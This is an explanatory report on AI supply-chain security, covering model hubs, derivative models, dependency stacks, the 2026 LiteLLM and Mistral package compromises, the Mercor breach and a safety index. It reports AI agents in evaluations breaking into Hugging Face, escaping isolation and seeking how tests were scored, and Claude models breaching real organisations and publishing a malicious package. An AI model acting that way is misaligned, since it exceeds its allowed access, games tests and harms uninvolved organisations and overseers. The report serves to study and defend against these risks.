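# Security practice across the AI supply chain beyond the frontier labs

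## Who supplies AI models, and what has to be secured?

The AI supply chain is everything involved in making an AI model and bringing it to users: training data, software, computers, the finished model, and the companies that store, alter or run it, or build products on it. The central part is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights and a fairly small amount of code are enough to run the model, so anyone who has a copy of the weights effectively has the model.

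Writing about AI security tends to concentrate on the "frontier labs", Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. But most models come from other developers. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, modify and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap small enough that many businesses could use either. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found large disparities in safety practice among developers and no common standard for deciding when a model is fit to publish.

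### From training data to an application

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in October 2026, illustrates the stages. The model has 763 billion weights and takes in text and images.

A model of this kind starts as data and code. The developer gathers material from web crawls, outside vendors and its own records, has people or software label some of it, and cleans the result. It doesn't control the sources it chooses. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a vendor can change how it cleans its data without telling anyone. The change then enters the training set unnoticed. Training runs on a cluster of graphics processors, owned or rented, and adjusts the weights over millions of small steps. A further round of training on ranked answers shapes how the model responds, including which requests it refuses.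 The developer has more control at this stage than at any later one, and its own logs are the only first-hand record of what happened.

DeepSeek then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the largest of the public sites, called hubs, that store and distribute models. DeepSeek decides which files appear under its name, and Hugging Face controls the accounts, the storage and the download page. Once someone has downloaded the files, neither company controls that copy.

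Other people then modify the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. They often save the result as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the exact model it was trained on. They may also quantise the model, storing each weight with less numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of accuracy. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own upload and 1.38 million for a compressed copy from ISTA-DASLab, an academic research group. Two other accounts offered versions labelled "abliterated" and "uncensored", terms for models altered to stop them refusing requests. Download counters measure file requests, not people, so the gap is weak evidence of how many people use each version. But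 many people who believe they are running DeepSeek's model are probably running a file that DeepSeek did not make.

Few organisations can run a model with 763 billion weights on their own machines. The rest use a host, a company that runs a model, often someone else's, and sells access to it. The host chooses which copy of the model to run, its numerical precision, the filters and the serving software. A router such as OpenRouter may receive requests first and pass each one to a host. The company that builds the application adds its own instructions, documents and tools, and its name may be the only one the user sees.

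Hugging Face uses AI models from other suppliers as well as distributing them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that the company did its forensic work on its own computers, using a Chinese open-weight model in a version redistributed by the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to 陳, in *Hugging Face執行長：中國AI靠開放權重模型領先 年底或反超美國*.

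The supply chain is shorter for a closed model because the same company trains, stores and usually hosts it. Customers receive only the model's answers, so they have no copy to fall back on when it changes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a widely quoted test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The product had changed under the same name, without any tampering.

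### The suppliers

Some companies develop both closed and open models. Google sells closed models and also publishes open-weight ones. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that people downloaded Google's open-weight models 418 million times in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 227 million times for Meta's. OpenAI has also published some open-weight models.

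Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba are large developers outside the frontier three, with the money to run a serious security programme if they choose to. Alibaba matters most as a supplier to other developers, since its Qwen family of more than 460 open models is the most common starting point for other people's work. Qwen ranks first on both Alibaba's figures and Hugging Face's, but Alibaba's are much higher and call for caution. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reported that Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derived models, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion downloads for the year and 151,448 derivatives.

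Other developers are known mainly for their open-weight releases. They include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and the phone maker Xiaomi, and the French company Mistral. Mistral's open releases can come with conditions. Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified licence with a revenue-based exception, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

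Many newer or less familiar organisations also supply models. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of notable open-weight models, had 817 entries from 270 organisations in September 2026. Some suppliers are not AI companies. For example, Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had a model trending on Hugging Face that October.

The most numerous suppliers are the people and small groups who adapt others' models. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of models built on other models, lists 134,553 descended from Qwen, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned versions and 9,564 quantised copies. The third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Original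 developers do little of this conversion work themselves. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), citing Hugging Face's mid-year report, reports that Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers.

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from 2.43 million in January and 2.96 million in August. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads each in total. Careful security checks on about 44,000 repositories would therefore cover nearly all downloads. Small repositories still matter, because a business may build on one that almost no one else has examined.

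It is harder to measure how much of the world's AI use runs on open-weight models, because the available figures come from intermediaries and none covers the whole market. Tech.eu reports that the open-weight share on OpenRouter had reached roughly a third by late 2025. By August 2026, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most text there, and seven of those eight were Chinese-built. 鉅亨網's *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包* reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building web applications. These samples overrepresent developers who compare models, and they leave out everyone who uses a frontier lab's own app or buys from it directly. A third is therefore a fair estimate for this kind of traffic but probably too high for AI use as a whole. Mozilla's developer survey also found that more developers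 used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but a smaller share of the open-model users had put one into production (51%, against 63% for closed models).

### Three different aims

Asking whether a developer is secure involves at least three separate questions. The first is whether it keeps unreleased weights, source code, and users' inputs secret. The second is whether users receive what the developer meant to send them, unaltered. The third is whether people can use the model to do harm.

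Security specialists have long called the first two confidentiality and integrity, and they usually add availability, which means the service is up when people need it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) defines AI security in these terms. Misuse does not fit the scheme very well, because a paying customer can persuade a model to help with a cyberattack without any secret leaking or any file changing.

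A developer can do well on one security aim and badly on another. If a thief copies a closed developer's weights, secrecy has failed about as badly as it can, but the original files are unchanged and every customer still gets the same answers from them.

Ultralytics publishes software for image-recognition models. Attackers used a template-injection flaw, which let them insert commands into text that a program fills in and processes, to publish versions of the company's package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The software was public, so they had no need to steal it. Nguyen and colleagues trace how developers noticed that the published package did not match what they expected, and how other projects that depended on it found the miner running in their own applications.

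DeepSeek's October release shows that a model's original files can stay intact without the developer being able to control misuse. The files can remain on the hub exactly as DeepSeek uploaded them, while another account on the same site offers a copy with the refusals removed.

These aims sometimes depend on each other. A closed developer's input filters and account monitoring work only while the weights stay on its servers, so its protection against misuse depends on keeping the weights secret. Integrity failures can also cause leaks. In early 2026, attackers distributed a tampered release of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many different models, and it sent them cloud credentials and access keys. Open-weight developers are also exposed to such leaks, because even after releasing one model's weights they have to protect their next model, their customers' data and the passwords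 to their hub accounts.

Preventing misuse can hinder defenders as well as attackers, because the same refusal can stop both. The other two aims mostly avoid this problem. Delangue complained that the safeguards on closed models restrict defenders. He runs a business built on open models and has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real because a request to analyse attack code looks much the same whoever sends it.

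### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

A customer who is suspicious of ordinary software has two good ways to check it. An engineer can read the source code. If someone else built the program from that code, the engineer can often rebuild it and compare the two files' hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). If the hashes differ, something in the build was different, possibly because of tampering.

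A model's weights are billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself, so people learn little by reading them. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained artefacts from those whose behaviour people can work out from the contents, such as scripts and configuration files. To find out what a model does, one has to run it, and a test covers only the inputs the tester thought to try. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so it can get through such tests.

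Repeating the training does not settle the matter either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In a large training run, many processors work at once and finish in a slightly different order each time. The tiny differences compound over millions of steps, and two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that either run was dishonest. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible. This slightly overstates the problem, because developers can force some training software to use a fixed order, although doing so slows training. For large models, though, nobody can count on a bit-for-bit repeat.

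In any case, outsiders usually lack the data and code used to train a model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, so "open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source". A Swiss public consortium has released weights, data and training code together, but that is rare.

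Some steps are easier to check. Converting a model from one file format to another normally gives the same output each time, and Cesarano and Monperrus count quantisation among the steps that people can check by hash. A user who knew the exact settings could repeat a third party's quantisation and compare the files. Users still can't check the training in the middle of the process this way.

Developers' own complaints are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and analysed 753 of them closely. Clashes between software packages and the unsafe loading of files were among the most frequent problems. Problems in the models and the data often had no concrete fix. The total number of posts is approximate because it relies on an automatic classifier that the researchers tested on only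 100 hand-labelled posts. The finding about missing fixes comes from posts that people read.

### The software underneath

A model's weights are surrounded by a lot of ordinary software, and a flaw in that software can undo careful work on the model. Much of it is dependencies, meaning software that a product needs but someone else supplies. To measure how much, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative stack of 48 open-source projects, all with documented use in production, that covers every job from collecting data to serving answers. They then counted all the packages these projects depend on, directly or indirectly.

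The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which expand to 11,508 packages once indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Operators who choose these projects therefore also take on, without choosing it, nearly four lines of dependency code for every line of project code. More than half of the projects' own code, 51 million lines, belongs to shared infrastructure such as containers, build systems and monitoring, which data collection, training and serving all rely on.

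The count leaves out graphics drivers and does not follow the dependencies of C and C++ components beyond the first level, so the true total for this stack is higher. But hardly any single company runs all 48 projects, and someone who only downloads and runs a model needs far fewer. Small developers get most of what they need from the same public packages that large ones use, but they have fewer people to notice when a package is compromised.

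## How does one supplier's security failure reach others?

A security failure spreads when one organisation holds another's passwords or data, or can run code on its machines. In March 2026 attackers used all three. They started with Trivy, a free security scanner, and used it to tamper with LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many models. The tampered package let an intruder into Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to AI developers, and Meta then stopped working with Mercor.

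### From a scanner to everyone who installed LiteLLM

LiteLLM works with more than 100 language models. Users download it about 3.4 million times a day, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). Many companies run it as a gateway for all their AI traffic, so a single machine may hold access keys for several model providers.

The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, reached the litellm Python package through Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traced the compromise of Trivy to an automated workflow on GitHub that an attacker had abused. On 19 March the attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's GitHub component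 to point to a malicious release, so projects that requested a familiar version received the attackers' code.

LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without pinning it, which means without naming one exact version, so it took whatever was current. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named two further causes. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, and the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases sat in that environment. A scanner has no need of those passwords, but this one could read them. (The two executives say the build ran on a service called CircleCI, while Snyk places the theft on GitHub's own build service. The mechanism is the same either way.)

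One of the stolen passwords was for PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install packages. The attackers used it to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and the source code on GitHub contained no malicious code.

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered the day before. Snyk also found code that installed a hidden program that checked for new instructions every five minutes.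 The installer's file checks passed because the attackers had published with genuine credentials.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, of the company FutureSearch, was testing a code editor plug-in that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until his computer ran out of memory. He traced the crash to the package and reported it at 11:48. He discovered the malware because of a bug in it, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. About an hour later, the attackers flooded a public report of the compromise with 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes, and closed the report using a LiteLLM maintainer's account.

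Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Snyk's timeline puts the block at about 13:38, roughly three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM still warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day might be affected, and the longer window is safer for anyone checking their own systems.

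Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies. Several other AI projects, including MLflow and DSPy, had to change their own settings that day to block the two bad versions.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock claimed the attackers had taken credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Both firms sell security services and may gain from a high figure. The theft of a credential also does not show that anyone used it, since the organisation may have cancelled it in time.

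### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to help train AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A contractor in this position can learn what a developer is trying to teach its next model, which the developer would normally guard closely.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, confirmed that the LiteLLM malware had given an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. Deleting a malicious package does not invalidate the passwords it has already sent out, so a package that was public for a few hours at most could lead to as much as a week of access.

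In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That could still be a lot of people, since The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported a class action affecting more than 40,000 people, less than 1% of five million. Mercor also said that no employee data was affected and that the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have Mercor's experts work on the customers' own platforms.

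The attackers' claims go much further. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* put the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ posted samples that appeared to include workplace messages, support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it plausible that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they don't show how much. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although researchers at the security company Wiz believed that it had begun working with TeamPCP. The most serious possibility is that the labs' training methods leaked, but the reports of this are unconfirmed.

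Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's unnamed sources, as relayed in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In a June statement, Mercor claimed that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Both can be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Investors still seem willing to back Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported early talks in July on a deal that would double the company's value.

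A customer in Meta's position can question its contractor about security, but it will rarely know which scanner the developers of the contractor's software use. This attack entered through that scanner.

After March, LiteLLM began to separate its build steps, replace permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones, and pin its tools. In October attackers got in by another route. Someone at the company had accidentally published a configuration file in May containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. An attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours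 of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach, though Mercor's confirmation in the spring came more than a week after that attack.

### A hub and a testing contractor

Hugging Face is to models roughly what PyPI is to Python packages. The July 2026 break-in there began as an OpenAI test of how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. Some of the agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and later published an *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In an independent investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,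 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

In this case, a frontier lab lost control of a test, which affected a company that thousands of smaller developers rely on. People usually worry about failures spreading the other way, from a small, careless supplier to a large, careful customer.

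How far a break-in at a hub can spread depends on what the intruder gets access to. An intruder who reads a developer's private files harms that developer and anyone whose data is in them. One who steals the developer's publishing token could do more harm by replacing a model under the developer's name, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. A few repositories account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, so a fairly small number of stolen tokens would be enough to reach most users.

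Contractors that test models can also link companies that otherwise compete. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at the three companies shared an evaluation contractor, Irregular. The Anthropic incidents were probably those it disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that in those incidents, Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that a malicious package one model put on PyPI ran on 15 systems.

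A shared contractor suggests a common cause but does not prove one, because each lab also decides what its model may do during a test and who monitors it. If the contractor's test setup was at fault, though, one lab's precautions would not have protected the others. Sharing an evaluator also creates a problem unrelated to break-ins, because an error in the evaluator's tests can appear in every lab's results. Agreement between those results is then weaker evidence than it seems.

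### Why a shared component changes the odds

To see why it matters whether suppliers' risks are connected, consider a hypothetical business that relies on 20 suppliers, each with a 5% chance of a breach in any year.

If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 suppliers get through the year without a breach is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 64%. The chance that all 20 are breached is 0.05^20, which is effectively zero.

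Now suppose the 20 suppliers have no risks of their own but all use one component, which has the same 5% chance of being compromised each year, and that a compromise reaches every supplier. The average is still one breached supplier a year (5% of 20), but in any given year there is a 95% chance that none are breached and a 5% chance that all 20 are.

| In one year | 20 independent risks | One shared risk |
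|---|---|---|
| Average number of breached suppliers | 1 | 1 |
| No supplier breached | 36% | 95% |
| At least one breached | 64% | 5% |
| Five or more breached | 0.3% | 5% |
| All 20 breached | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

A business whose suppliers fail independently should expect frequent small problems, but it can usually switch to another supplier while the first one recovers. If the suppliers share a component, most years are quiet, but when that component fails there is no other supplier to switch to. A business that looks only at the average, or only at its suppliers' recent records, will miss this difference. Recent records can mislead because the shared component has a 77% chance of causing no trouble in five years.

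Real suppliers face a mixture of independent and shared risks. If each of 20 suppliers has a 4% annual risk of its own and a 1% annual risk from a component they all share, each supplier's total risk is still almost exactly 5%, so separate security questionnaires would show no change. But the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is about 1%, compared with practically zero if their risks were entirely independent.

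The example overstates how far a compromise spreads, because a compromised component seldom reaches everyone who uses it. If only a quarter of the 20 suppliers install the bad version, the compromise hits about five of them. In March, people who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM were safe, although a project that stays on an old version also misses the security fixes in newer ones. A project can also avoid a compromise by not using the component at all. When attackers planted malicious code in Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never loads that package, according to a second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026).

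The shared component may carry more than the 5% risk assumed for an ordinary supplier. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, includes a model that compares the attacker's and defender's ratios of the cost of effort to the value of success. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the attacker keeps pressing and the defender has to do everything it can. In this model, a widely used package is at a disadvantage, because an attacker who compromises it can profit from thousands of organisations, whereas its maintainers bear only their own share of the damage and will tend to spend accordingly. However, a popular component can also attract more money and expert scrutiny than 20 obscure ones, so it isn't necessarily less safe. LiteLLM was popular in 2026, but its security apparently didn't match its popularity.

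### Whose effort decides the outcome?

Whether one supplier's good security helps the others depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's basic model makes this precise. Each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, pays *cᵢ* for each unit of it, and gains *vᵢ* if the whole system holds. The chance that the system holds is *P(F)*, where each extra unit of *F* helps less than the one before. With two parties, *F* can take three forms:

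- Total effort: *F* = *x₁* + *x₂*, as when two builders strengthen the same wall.
- Weakest link: *F* = min(*x₁*, *x₂*), as when an enemy attacks the wall at its lowest point.
- Best shot: *F* = max(*x₁*, *x₂*), as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

A party deciding alone adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, or *vP′(x)* = *c*. As an invented example, let *P* be 1 − *e*^(−*x*), so that each party prefers a reliability of 1 − *c/v*. A large lab that values security at 100 times the unit cost of effort would choose 99%, while a small supplier that values it at 5 times that cost would choose 80%.

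Under best shot, the lab does all the work and the system is 99% reliable. The small supplier spends nothing and still benefits, which is the "free riding" of Varian's title. In this example, total effort gives the same outcome. Under weakest link, the system is at most 80% reliable however much the lab cares, and the lab has no reason to spend more than the small supplier because the extra spending would not improve reliability.

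Varian shows that adding parties to a weakest-link system makes it less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include someone for whom security is more expensive. If the parties are identical, their number makes no difference. So a long supply chain is a problem mainly because security is much more expensive for some members than for others.

Misuse comes close to the weakest-link case. A criminal planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will help with the attack, and will naturally go to the least guarded one. A poorly guarded model that can't do the job adds no danger, so a lab's safeguards on a new ability are worth most while no less guarded model has that ability. They lose much of their value when one catches up.

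Data exposure usually adds up across suppliers. Suppose a developer uses five contractors, and each holds records on a different 10,000 people and has a 5% yearly chance of leaking them. On average, 2,500 people's records would be exposed each year. If one contractor halves its risk, that figure falls by 250, whether or not the other four improve. This differs from Varian's total effort, in which the parties' combined work protects a single system, because each contractor here protects a separate system and the losses are added together.

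If all five contractors hold the same secret, such as the plan for training the next model, one leak is enough to lose it. The chance that at least one contractor leaks it is 22.6%. Halving the risk at one contractor lowers that only to 20.6%, while giving the secret to only one contractor lowers it to 5%. A developer will often gain more by sharing such secrets with fewer suppliers than by pressing each supplier to improve its security.

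Finding a flaw in shared software is close to a "best shot" problem, in which the single most successful effort determines the result for everyone. McMahon worked for one small company, but once he published his report, every user of LiteLLM could act on it. Further discoveries of the same malware would have added little. This is an advantage of shared components, because one well-funded security team can protect thousands of developers who could never afford their own. The drawback is that everyone has a reason to leave the searching to someone else. Although LiteLLM had millions of downloads a day, nobody looked for the malware until a computer crashed.

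Fixes are harder to distribute than warnings. PyPI could remove the malicious versions for everybody at once, but each victim had to replace its own stolen keys, so that part of the repair depended on the victims with the weakest security. According to TechRadar, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen credentials nearly five months after the March attack and found that they still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

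## How secure are the developers outside the leading labs?

Outsiders can rarely see how well a developer protects its systems, so most comparisons rely on what companies choose to publish. The broadest recent one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well above every other developer it covers. However, the index mainly grades safety planning and openness. Much less evidence exists on how hard it would be to break into any of these companies.

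### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its Summer 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on the American scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

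Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 (C+), and Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33 (F). The three frontier labs average about 2.3 and the other six about 0.75. Of those six, Meta is closest to the frontier labs at 1.32, and the remaining five average 0.64.

The index examines how companies assess the cyber risks their models pose to others, and its scores do not rate the companies' own security. A developer could test very carefully whether its model can write attack code and still leave its own servers poorly protected. The Future of Life Institute describes the index on its web page as covering "key safety and security domains", but acknowledges in the full report that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

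Some of the indicators have little to do with security. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the Institute's survey. A sixth of the overall score depends on plans for controlling future AI systems that might threaten humanity's survival, and all six companies outside the three frontier labs got an F there. Leaving that area out would slightly widen the gap between the two groups, because the frontier labs also did badly in it.

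The area closest to security covers safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing severe risks, including how they will contain their models. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its plans to RAND's security levels, a scale of protection for model weights. But they were grading a written commitment, and the Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

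The index also reports that, by default, all nine companies train on at least some of their users' conversations, although several exempt business customers. Alibaba gives users no way to opt out. The Institute cites a 2025 finding by China's National Cyber Security Information Center that Z.ai's chatbot had collected more information than its users had authorised. An intruder can steal any data a company stores, and the frontier labs also store a great deal.

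### Public signs of a security programme

The table combines the index scores with the Future of Life Institute's findings, as of 3 June 2026, on bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), safety frameworks and outside testing. "None found" means the institute's researchers found no public programme. The last column refers to each developer's flagship model at the time.

| Developer | Score | Safety framework | Bug bounty listed in the index | Outside testing before release | Flagship weights |
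|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Published | Private: jailbreaks and security flaws, up to $35,000 | Yes | Closed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Published | Biology-related jailbreaks, up to $25,000 | Yes | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Published | AI flaws and abuse, up to $20,000 | Yes | Closed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Published | Privacy and security flaws, up to $30,000 | Yes | Closed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | None | None found | None, by its own account | Public |
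| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | None | None found | No public mention | Closed |
| xAI | 0.65 | Published | Ordinary security flaws only, up to $20,000 | Not specified | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None | None found | No public mention | Public |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None | None found | No public mention | Public |

Meta's entries look much like a frontier lab's. Meta did better than OpenAI on one point, because outside testing of its model ended before the company used the model widely in-house. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use had begun. None of the nine companies, including the frontier labs, reported hiring independent experts to check its safety evaluations.

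xAI is a more awkward case. Its bounty covers weak logins, exposed data and similar flaws, and it excludes anything to do with the model's behaviour. According to the programme's page, staff usually assess a report within about a day and resolve it within about three weeks. For someone asking whether xAI can keep its secrets, this is the useful kind of bounty. But the index's bounty indicator concentrates on model behaviour, so the programme probably earned xAI little credit.

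The lack of a public bug bounty is only weak evidence of poor security. A company may accept reports by email, or pay researchers through an invitation-only scheme, as Anthropic does. A small developer may also have good reason to delay starting a bounty, because it would attract a lot of reports that staff would have to read.

Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the index began. Z.ai's answer counts against it. The other four may have done some testing, but a customer who gave them the benefit of the doubt would be penalising Z.ai for its honesty.

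Public documents may also understate what Chinese developers do. Chinese rules require some AI providers to file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before launch. The Institute suggests this could partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. Foreign customers can't tell how thorough a required assessment was without seeing it.

Mistral came last in the index, but it publishes security notices. Mistral AI's *Security advisories* lists two for 2026, one in March about access to files in its developer service and one in May about a supply-chain attack. The index has no indicator specifically for such notices or for outside certification of a company's security.

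The six companies outside the frontier three are also an unrepresentative sample. The Institute mainly chose developers of the most capable models and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Moonshot AI and Xiaomi are absent, as are the hundreds of smaller organisations that publish models. The index therefore provides no evidence about developers with ten employees, which a customer would have most reason to worry about.

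### What the test results add

On misuse, the index includes test results as well as documents, and the gap between the two groups is less consistent. HarmBench measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its refusals. On a scale where 1 is best, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6 Max Preview scored 0.99, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.91, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87. DeepSeek's model scored 0.68 and Mistral's 0.47.

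The frontier labs' models do better on Agent Red Teaming, a test in which attackers try to make AI agents break their rules. The attackers' methods include prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. The frontier labs' models scored between 41.5 and 68, where lower is better, while the models from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral scored between 75.8 and 90.9. Meta and Alibaba had no score.

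At least one developer outside the three frontier labs matches them at refusing harmful requests, but all four that took the agent test did worse than those labs. A business that lets an agent read its email should probably give more weight to the agent test. The Institute collected these results in May 2026, and several of the companies have since released newer models. Neither test measures how well a company protects its own machines.

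### The Mistral breach of May 2026

In May 2026, TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, spread a worm, or self-copying malicious software, named Mini Shai-Hulud. It travelled through TanStack, a free collection of software for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* put TanStack's downloads at more than 177 million a week. The worm stole developers' credentials, which attackers could use to tamper with the packages those developers published.

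Mistral publishes packages that let programmers connect their applications to its models. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026, advisory MAI-2026-002), infected versions appeared on the package registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the npm versions were available for 188 minutes, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May. The infected Python version was available for roughly three hours on 12 May.

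The nine infected JavaScript versions did no damage because they called a file that did not exist. When a program on a Linux machine loaded the Python version, 2.4.6, the package downloaded a second file and ran it in the background to collect credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, warned that the package would also try to spread to every other package it could reach.

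In its advisory, Mistral listed the affected versions, gave commands for finding them, and told customers to replace every secret that an infected machine could have read. It traced the incident to one developer's device and reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May.

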